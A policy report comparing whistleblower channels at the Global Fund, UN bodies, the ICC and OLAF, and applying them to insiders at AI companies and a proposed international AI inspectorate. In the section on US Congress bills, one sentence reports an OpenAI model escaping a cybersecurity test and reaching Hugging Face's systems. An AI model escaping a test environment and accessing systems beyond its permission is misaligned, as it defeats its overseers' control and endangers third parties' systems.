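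The office encourages complaints through a campaign called "I Speak Out Now". Its website has an online reporting form, case studies, videos and quizzes about fraud and abuse, and a toolkit for organisations that run grants. Staff also hold events, often in countries where they are conducting an audit or investigation. They held 15 in 2024 but only four in 2025. The four events in 2025 trained more than 360 people. The target was ten awareness activities for 2025 and is six for 2026.

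### Starting inquiries without a complaint

The Inspector General's office developed a method in 2024 for finding suspicious activity from risk criteria and other intelligence, so that it could rely less on whistleblowers. It piloted the method in the procurement review that led to two investigations in 2025. The office plans three more proactive integrity reviews in 2026, but it also expects to pursue about 18 cases that start from allegations, so whistleblowers will remain important.

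This approach suits frauds that leave traces in documents. In Mauritania, as many as ten companies pretended to compete for contracts though one person owned or ran them all. An investigator could look for this by comparing the bids' owners, addresses and layout, without waiting for someone to complain. The recycled photographs were also in files that the Fund had a right to inspect.

Other abuses are much harder to find this way. Officials in Mauritania made charities hand back part of their grants in cash, typically 10% to 50%, and the charities covered the missing money with false invoices. An analyst might find the invoices, but would need a witness to learn who had demanded the cash. Sexual exploitation may leave no trace in the accounts. The office should therefore restore its outreach events, especially in the four countries where complaints fell, as it expands the proactive reviews.

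## Outside review of policies and investigators

In 2018, the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), which examines how organisations across the UN system are run, published the first system-wide assessment of their whistleblower policies. *Review of Whistle-blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018) rated 23 policies covering 28 organisations and included a staff survey, which gave some evidence of what happened in practice.

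### How the policies scored

The inspectors developed five criteria with an outside expert and divided them into 22 indicators. They judged whether each policy, together with related documents such as investigation guidelines, addressed an indicator fully, partly or not at all.

| Criterion | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | Choice of channels, confidentiality, complaints against the organisation's head | Three organisations met every indicator |
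| Protection against retaliation | Ways to report retaliation and get protection | All organisations met the indicators at least partly |
| Support for people who report | Informal advice; an outside appeal if the ethics office rejects a claim | Four met every indicator |
| Handling of reports | Record-keeping, time limits, outside investigators | One met every indicator |
| Clarity | A single public document, in all working languages, with examples | Most fell short |

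No policy met all 22 indicators. Across the 23 policies, the inspectors rated 295 of 506 indicators (58.3%) as fully met. This percentage gives every indicator the same weight, so a policy earns as much credit for giving clear examples as for letting staff report the organisation's head.

Organisations could also contest their ratings. The inspectors changed 175 of them, raising 155 and lowering 20. The organisations may have known of documents the inspectors had missed, but they had little reason to challenge a rating that was too generous.

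Procedures for complaints against leaders were particularly weak. In most of the organisations, the head decided what to do about misconduct. Only the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the UN agency for Palestinian refugees (UNRWA) and the World Intellectual Property Organization had full provisions for reporting both the head and the chief of oversight. The Universal Postal Union sent reports to an outside accounting firm, but the firm needed the Director-General's approval to open an investigation.

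The inspectors also wanted an independent appeal for people whose retaliation claims the ethics office rejected at the first stage. They pointed out that the International Labour Organization's tribunal had ruled for the complainant in 66% of retaliation-related cases, all from organisations without such an appeal. This suggests that those organisations were rejecting some good claims, although people with weak cases may be less likely to go to a tribunal.

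### What staff said about reporting

The survey ran in late 2017 and drew 15,862 responses from a workforce of more than 150,000. Anyone could take part, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The survey was available only in English and French.

About 45% of respondents said they had witnessed or known of misconduct in the previous five years, and 47% of those had reported it. The inspectors compared this reporting rate with a median of 59% in an international survey of public and private employees, but differences between the two surveys could explain part of the gap.

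People most often stayed silent because they believed the organisation would do nothing. Fear was also widespread. Among witnesses who did not report, 57% did not trust the organisation to keep their names confidential and protect them. Among respondents, 60.4% either thought that reporting a superior would affect their career or appraisal or were unsure whether it would. Witnesses on temporary contracts reported less often (39.3%) than those on permanent ones (51.3%), and consultants, interns and other non-staff were among the least likely to report. Fewer than half the policies protected non-staff, who made up about 45% of the workforce.

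Of those who had reported misconduct or taken part in an audit or investigation, 12.8% said they had suffered retaliation. Only 40% of these people told anyone in the organisation about it, and about a quarter of that group went to an ethics office.

Official figures miss most retaliation. Eighteen organisations received 278 retaliation complaints between 2012 and 2016, found a prima facie case in 62 and substantiated 20. If all respondents answered the relevant questions, the survey percentages imply that at least 430 of them experienced retaliation over a similar period, and the survey reached only about a tenth of the workforce. Some of the 430 may have blamed retaliation for an ordinary bad appraisal. Even so, a low number of complaints does not show that retaliation is rare.

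The inspectors also interviewed 17 people who had reported misconduct or retaliation. In all but one of the cases where the accused was more senior, the source described retaliation. The inspectors could not check these accounts with the organisations without revealing their sources.

### What happened to the recommendations

The review made 11 recommendations, to be carried out by 2020. They included independent channels for complaints against executive heads, anonymous reporting in every working language, mandatory training for managers and a staff survey every two years.

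It is hard to establish how many of these the organisations carried out. UNDP, UNICEF and two others adopted new policies in 2018 while the inspectors were finishing their report, too late to affect the ratings. The inspectors had already been questioning these organisations for months, so the review may have prompted some of the changes, but not all of them can be attributed to it.

According to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, the JIU later reviewed the UN system's investigation offices, internal appeals and ombudsmen. The JIU planned to publish data in the first half of 2026 showing which recommendations each organisation had accepted and implemented. But the organisations supply their own data, and the head of an organisation can mark a recommendation as implemented after issuing a new procedure, even if nobody follows it. The JIU's 2026 programme also includes a study of whether its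 recommendations produced results, which would be a better test than the implementation data.

The inspectors recommended that every organisation publish an annual report on its misconduct and retaliation cases, including the allegations, findings and outcomes. Outsiders can easily check whether an organisation does this. The UN Ethics Office publishes yearly totals, but not its reasons for rejecting retaliation claims.

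### Pressure from donors and campaigners

According to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017), Congress passed a law that withheld 15% of US contributions to an international organisation unless the Secretary of State reported that the organisation had adopted best practices for protecting whistleblowers. By April 2017 the US had used this power only once. The foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted the government to use it more often.

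A threat that is rarely carried out can still change policies if changing them is cheap. Suppose an organisation receives $100 million a year from the US and believes it has a 5% chance of losing 15% of that money (the amount and the chance are invented). The expected loss is $750,000. That would justify paying lawyers to rewrite the retaliation policy, but perhaps not hiring more investigators or setting up an independent appeal. The threat also has little effect on an organisation that expects the US to cut its contribution anyway.

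Campaign groups apply pressure through individual cases, as the Government Accountability Project did when it represented Anders Kompass. Publicity seems to change written rules. Cronin and Afifi found that most UN retaliation policies began as responses to well-known cases or to requests from member states, and they attributed the UN's 2017 revision to the first Wasserstrom ruling. But a policy written after a scandal tends to address the fault that caused the scandal, and may leave others uncorrected.

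### The Global Fund's top rating

Two outside assessors examined the Global Fund's investigators in April 2025 and rated the whole investigation process "Level 5 Optimized", the highest maturity level. The Global Fund's *Strategic Evaluation for the Office of the Inspector General* (2025) also records that the investigations unit generally conformed with 47 principles agreed by international investigative offices. Among other things, the principles require an office to accept anonymous complaints, look for evidence on both sides and seek corroboration.

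The rating mainly concerns how well the office organises its work. The assessors read a sample of investigation reports for structure and clarity, but did not evaluate whether the conclusions were right. They also did not sample rejected complaints, at least as part of that exercise, so wrongly rejecting a sound complaint would not have lowered the office's score.

This helps explain how an office could receive the top rating in a year when it missed its substantiation target and took almost three years, on average, to draft a report for publication. The assessors did list the time between sending findings to those concerned and publishing the report as a continuing problem from the previous assessment in 2021, and they asked the office to shorten its investigations. They also told it to address concerns from surveys about whistleblowing.

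The 2021 assessment suggested that the Inspector General handle all cases of misconduct by the Fund's own staff. The Fund instead moved these cases from its human resources department to its chief ethics officer, which may still be an improvement.

An outside reviewer can also identify a problem without being able to fix it. *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026), by the UN's Independent Audit Advisory Committee, reported that OIOS received a record 2,051 cases in 2025, 16% more than in 2023. OIOS had shortened its average completion time to 10.6 months, but its backlog was still growing. The peacekeeping budget would pay for 56 investigation posts instead of 64. The committee warned that OIOS might struggle to meet its responsibilities, but supported the reduced budget "under the circumstances".

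### Whether better policies lead to more reporting

The JIU review allows a rough comparison between policies and behaviour. It groups the 28 organisations by size and gives the share of witnesses in each group who reported misconduct. It also shows how many of the six indicators on reporting channels each organisation fully met. In the table, the five organisations that use the UN Secretariat's policy have the Secretariat's score.

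| Size of organisation | Number | Reporting indicators fully met | Witnesses who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8 | 79% | About 50% |
| Medium | 9 | 74% | 39.3% |
| Small | 11 | 64% | 41.2% |

Large organisations had the best policies and the most reporting. But medium-sized organisations scored well above small ones on policy, and their staff reported slightly less than staff at small ones. Three groups are too few to show whether better policies lead to more reporting, and large organisations differ in other ways. For instance, 16% of their staff were unfamiliar with the policies, compared with 28% to 30% elsewhere, and a policy is unlikely to encourage reporting among staff who don't know it.

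The effect on retaliation is even harder to measure. If a new policy works, complaints could rise even as retaliation falls, because more people may trust the ethics office enough to complain. Enquiries about retaliation at the UN Ethics Office more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, which could mean that trust had grown, that retaliation had increased, or both. Repeating the JIU's survey with the same questions would help separate these explanations, because it also reaches people who never complained.

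### The allegations against the ICC Prosecutor

Karim Khan, a British barrister, became ICC Prosecutor in 2021. In 2024 he was accused of sexual misconduct with a female aide, which he has consistently denied. The Court already had an office for such complaints, the Independent Oversight Mechanism. The Prosecutor has no authority over the Mechanism, which reports to the Assembly of States Parties, where member states oversee the Court's management.

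A third party made the first report, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *President of the ASP statement on alleged misconduct*. The Associated Press' *ICC chief prosecutor won’t step down during probe into misconduct accusations* says the oversight office closed its inquiry after five days. Khan later asked the office to investigate as well.

In November 2024, after the allegations had become public, the president of the Assembly of States Parties, Päivi Kaukoranta, announced an outside investigation. The Assembly cited the oversight office's "victim-centred approach" and the perception of possible conflicts of interest, and said the office did not object. That approach may have made the office reluctant to proceed on a report from someone other than the alleged victim. This would be a respectable reason for stopping, but stopping left a serious allegation against the Court's most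 powerful investigator unexamined for months.

The Assembly gave the investigation to OIOS, which had no stake in the Court's internal politics. But Khan stayed in his post until May 2025, when he went on leave and his two deputies took over. For the first six months, investigators may have had to question people about Khan while he was still running their office. Sending him on paid leave at the start would have protected potential witnesses without prejudging the result.

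The investigation was slow. Opinio Juris' *Failing the Institution* (2025) noted that nobody had published a result almost a year after the announcement. OIOS eventually gathered more than 5,000 pages of evidence and wrote a 150-page report, according to media accounts cited by ABILA (2026), the American branch of the International Law Association. ABC News' *A sexual misconduct probe against ICC's chief prosecutor* (2026), an AP story, reports that OIOS found evidence of "nonconsensual sexual contact" in Khan's office, at his home and on a work trip.

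The Assembly of States Parties' *Statement by the ASP Presidency* (2025) explained that the Assembly's executive committee had arranged for outside judges to assess the OIOS report under the Court's own law. The three judges did not find the evidence conclusive enough. The committee nevertheless found serious misconduct and suspended Khan on 8 June 2026. The Assembly removed him on 24 July, with 82 of the 125 member states finding serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty. According to NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), he was the first chief prosecutor to lose the post this way.

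According to documents seen by the AP, Khan had a sexual relationship with the aide and tried to stop her from pursuing her allegations. He disputes this. The aide had gone on leave by June 2026. Danya Chaikel, from the International Federation for Human Rights, described her to the AP as "almost invisible" in the process.

Khan's lawyer, Tayab Ali, said that the investigation had found no misconduct, and that the Assembly had excluded Khan from the session and refused to let him make submissions. Kaukoranta replied that the Assembly had fully respected Khan's right to due process, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the Court, called the proceedings "outlandish". In response to the removal, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to protect the Court's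 independence and urged the Court to ensure a safe workplace.

The disagreement between the committee and the judges is the best argument for Khan's side. The judges' role was to assist the committee, which could lawfully reach its own conclusion. Evidence can also make misconduct likely without being conclusive, so OIOS and the judges need not have disagreed about every fact. But an organisation that asks judges for a legal opinion and then departs from it should publicly explain why. The Court also had to write new rules during the case, which made it easier to suspect that states were choosing a procedure to get the result they wanted.

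Politics made that suspicion worse. Khan had obtained an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the US had sanctioned Khan. Some of his supporters argued that the warrants were at stake. The Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands, Ammar Hijazi, disagreed, saying the vote was not a "political proxy vote", according to ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026). The warrants remain in force unless judges withdraw them.

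Khan cannot appeal his removal, but he can complain to an employment tribunal in Geneva. His lawyer has promised a legal challenge. In early September 2026, the deputies were still in charge and the Assembly had not announced a timetable for electing a successor.

### OLAF's Supervisory Committee and the Dalli case

OLAF's Supervisory Committee has much less power over OLAF than the Assembly has over the ICC Prosecutor. Its five outside experts monitor how the office investigates and give opinions to the Director-General. They cannot interfere in current investigations or dismiss anyone.

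The limits of this role became clear in 2012. Swedish Match, a tobacco company, complained that a Maltese businessman had asked it for money to influence tobacco legislation through his contacts with John Dalli, the EU's health commissioner. OLAF found no conclusive evidence that Dalli had taken part, but concluded that he knew about the approach. Dalli denied wrongdoing and left office that October.

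The committee criticised OLAF for opening the case within a day of receiving the information, and its Director-General, Giovanni Kessler, for taking part in the investigation himself. OLAF defended its conduct. An allegation against a serving commissioner was urgent, and Kessler's involvement might have shielded junior staff from political pressure. But he also had to approve the final report, and having questioned the witnesses himself, he was badly placed to judge whether the questioning was fair.

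The EU's General Court ruled against Dalli in 2015, finding that he had resigned voluntarily, and in 2019 it rejected his claim for damages over how OLAF and the Commission had treated him. These rulings support OLAF's position that it did not act unlawfully towards him, though a lawful investigation can still fall short of good practice.

A later change to OLAF's rules created a Controller of procedural guarantees, who handles complaints from people under investigation. Someone in Dalli's position could now object while the case is still open. A source who thinks OLAF has mishandled a report cannot use this procedure.

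## Channels for AI company employees and proposals for an inspectorate

Until an AI inspectorate exists, an engineer who thinks a company is endangering the public has to approach a national or regional regulator. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose AI models, has the closest equivalent to the channels at the five bodies. California law protects some employees, and members of the US Congress have proposed wider protection.

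### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission launched its AI Act whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a company that makes general-purpose models or certain other AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Other people have to use a second channel, which requires their identity and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. An independent researcher outside the company therefore can't report a violation anonymously through either tool.

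Eligible sources can have an anonymous dialogue much like the one OLAF offers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. They can expect feedback within three months, or six in some cases.

For the first eight months after the Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, sources had little legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect people whose employers retaliated because a report broke a non-disclosure agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations. It protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, according to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu.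 This coverage is much broader than that of the UN's policy on retaliation.

But the protection depends on where the source works. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which publishes guidance for insiders, it applies to people whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but probably can't rely on the directive if the company finds out. The engineer may qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but only by a separate procedure. For many of the best-placed sources, anonymity is therefore the main protection the EU can offer.

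The Commission's page gives no usage figures, so it is unclear how many people have reported or whether they answered questions. It is also hard to judge how the AI Office follows up on reports. The office gained the power to demand access to models only on 2 August 2026, so it could not use that power to act on a December 2025 report until eight months later. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It is not publicly known whether an insider's report prompted any of these requests.

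### California's SB 53

The governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, on 29 September 2025. The state's ordinary whistleblower protection covers any employee who reports that a company has broken SB 53's safety requirements, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The new protection for reporting a catastrophic risk, which may not involve any violation, covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing such risks.

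Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's computers learns that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. If her job has nothing to do with risk, she may have to identify a broken rule before the law protects her. A colleague on the safety team would need only reasonable cause to believe that the risk was catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that threshold, which is still high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

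In California, protected employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them or a colleague authorised to investigate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employers must give staff written notice of their rights every year. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

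Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes removed contractors and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford the lower penalty.

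The attorney general's office also has to work out whether a technical report is true. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says the office announced that it was hiring an AI expert. This is a sensible start, but one expert could fall behind if several reports arrived in the same month.

### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers. Private-sector employees usually have protection only for reporting specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and a dangerous AI model may not break any law. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

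Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and companies could not use contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protection as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended it to contractors. The amendment probably has a better chance of becoming law, because Congress has to pass a defence bill each year.

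Other proposals cover part of the same ground:

- The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower provisions. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports. Congress had not passed that bill by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.
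- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips and let them do so anonymously. It has passed the Senate, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).
- A House bill from October 2026 would protect current and former workers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). Many AI companies would probably fall under it.

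Even with a ban on retaliation, employees would still have to show why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Companies can also put pressure on people who have already left. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

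### What research on AI agreements assumes about insiders

Each of these channels leads to a single government or to the EU. Interest in an international body is growing. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". The US and China, the states that matter most, were not among the original signatories, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes international regulation.

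On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Policymakers promised "secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers with reasonable concerns about systemic risks. The declaration sets no deadline and does not say who would receive the reports.

Most researchers who have gone into more detail treat insider reports as one of several ways to check compliance with an agreement, but they assume different things about how a source would reach the inspectors and what would happen next.

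| Work | Channel | Protection | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Secure anonymous reporting, perhaps with regular interviews | Job protection and legal support, including across borders | Comparison with satellite images, energy use and trade data |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Regular visits to a building that the inspectors secure | Visits of equal length for everyone; possibly asylum | Comparison with company declarations and chip monitoring |
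| Scher, 2026 | Secure channels, some of them anonymous | Rules against retaliation; asylum for the source and family | International search warrants and short-notice inspections |
| Beri and Baker, 2026 | A lawyer or an anonymous website | A ban on retaliation; witness protection; visas | A well-staffed office that checks tips and advises sources |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes whistleblowers as a "national technical means", a method that one state can use without another's permission. The paper notes that a state could stop its engineers from contacting foreign inspectors, and suggests regular interviews as a remedy. But those interviews would need the suspected state's consent, so the strongest version of the method, which includes them, doesn't really belong in that category.

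In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that consent is necessary and design a channel on that basis. They describe six layers of verification, including monitoring devices on chips, national intelligence and whistleblower programmes. Encrypted websites may not help someone whose screen is under video surveillance, so each state would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long conversation would not reveal who had reported something.

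During the visit, an employee could privately check what the company had declared about their own work. Suppose a company declares that a training run used 2,000 chips, but an engineer who worked on it knows it used 6,000 (these numbers are invented). She could report the discrepancy without knowing whether it broke the agreement. The state and the inspectors would agree in advance on what employees could disclose, and employees could not hand over models or code. This is the most convincing of the proposed channels because employees who know of no violation would also visit, so a visit alone would not expose a source. However, a state could leave people who know about a violation off the list. The paper suggests comparing the list with publications and social media, but this would work poorly for engineers who have never published anything.

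*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also calls for asylum and for channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It estimates that states could set up such programmes in under a year. That seems realistic for a promise of asylum, but optimistic for a channel that requires rival governments to agree on buildings, visits and lists of names.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests in its notes to Article X that insiders could report banned research or new chips diverted from monitoring. They might do so because they fear the technology themselves. The notes are cautious about rewards, because other states may see these as payments to citizens for betraying their own countries.

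Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, takes a more favourable view of rewards in a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He suggests modelling them on the SEC's programme, which pays sources 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. The paper examines 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. The SEC model fits a company better than a government, because if a state runs the secret project, there may be no fine from which to pay the source.

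*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best evidence on how insiders behave. It covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation from employers or others, depending on how unclear cases are counted. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least 40% had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their report. The same doubt was the most common reason for silence in the UN survey.

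Only 13% of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, but this is weak evidence of how many future sources would want it, because the cases came from lists of famous whistleblowers and people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent.

### How the setting differs from the five bodies

An AI inspectorate would deal with far fewer organisations than the World Bank, which has contractors all over the world. Baker and colleagues found that developers credited 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. An inspectorate could realistically brief all of them on how to report. But a small workforce makes sources easier to identify. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and if a report contained a detail that only 5% of them knew, the company would have about four suspects. The number of possible sources will also fall as AI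 systems take over more of the research.

The evidence is also harder to check. An investigator can compare a forged invoice with a bank record, but checking a report about a training method may require someone who can read the code. The source may be unable to supply that code without breaking trade secret or official secrecy laws. The problem is worst for banned research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic advances used in two major models required less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Insiders' reports would be most valuable in these cases, but the inspectorate would have little else to confirm them with.

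Violations could also end before a normal inquiry had properly started. Among the 19 cases in which Beri and Baker could date the end of continuing wrongdoing, the median duration was three years. Suppose a prohibited training run lasts 90 days and an engineer reports it after 30. If the inspectorate took 50 days to screen the report, as the Global Fund's Inspector General did on average in 2025, it would have ten days left to stop the run. If inspectors arrived after the run ended, someone might already have copied the finished model.

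The hardest case is a project that the government itself runs or protects. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds it unclear how far existing US law would protect whistleblowers inside a government-led effort to build highly capable AI. They could struggle to meet even the "substantial and specific" test in Grassley's bill, because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

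Another country's whistleblower law would help little, because *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that a programme run by one state cannot easily reach insiders in another state's projects. An engineer who contacted foreign inspectors might also be committing a crime at home. Asylum could protect someone who managed to leave, but the ICC's experience in Kenya suggests that it would probably not protect the parents and colleagues left behind. The World Bank can exclude a contractor, but the inspectorate would have no comparable power unless the agreement gave it control over something the government needed.

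### What 100 reports a year might produce

The table estimates how many investigations an inspectorate would open if it received 100 reports a year, based on the rates at which three of the five bodies opened investigations, according to their latest annual figures.

| Body | Rate | Investigations from 100 reports | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank (INT) | 1.5% | 1 or 2 | All complaints |
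| Global Fund | 6% | 6 | All complaints |
| OLAF | 22% | 22 | Completed screenings |

Most of the gap between OLAF and the others comes from differences in which reports are counted. As a share of everything OLAF received, its rate would be about five investigations per 100 reports, close to the Global Fund's six.

INT's rate may be lower partly because it receives irrelevant mail. An AI inspectorate might receive little of this if it accepted reports only from people with a professional connection to an AI company, as the EU tool does, but a general web form could bring in thousands of complaints about chatbots. The figure of 100 is also invented, and nobody has published figures from an AI channel that could replace it.

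With so few reports, the number of investigations would also depend on chance. If each of 100 reports a year had an independent 1.5% chance of leading to an investigation, the inspectorate would open none in about 22% of years (0.985¹⁰⁰). A year without investigations would therefore show neither that companies were complying nor that the channel had failed.

With few reports, the inspectorate could also examine each one more thoroughly. Spending two working days on each of 100 reports would take 200 days, or roughly one investigator's working year. OLAF would need about 50 investigators to do the same for the 4,961 items it received in 2025.
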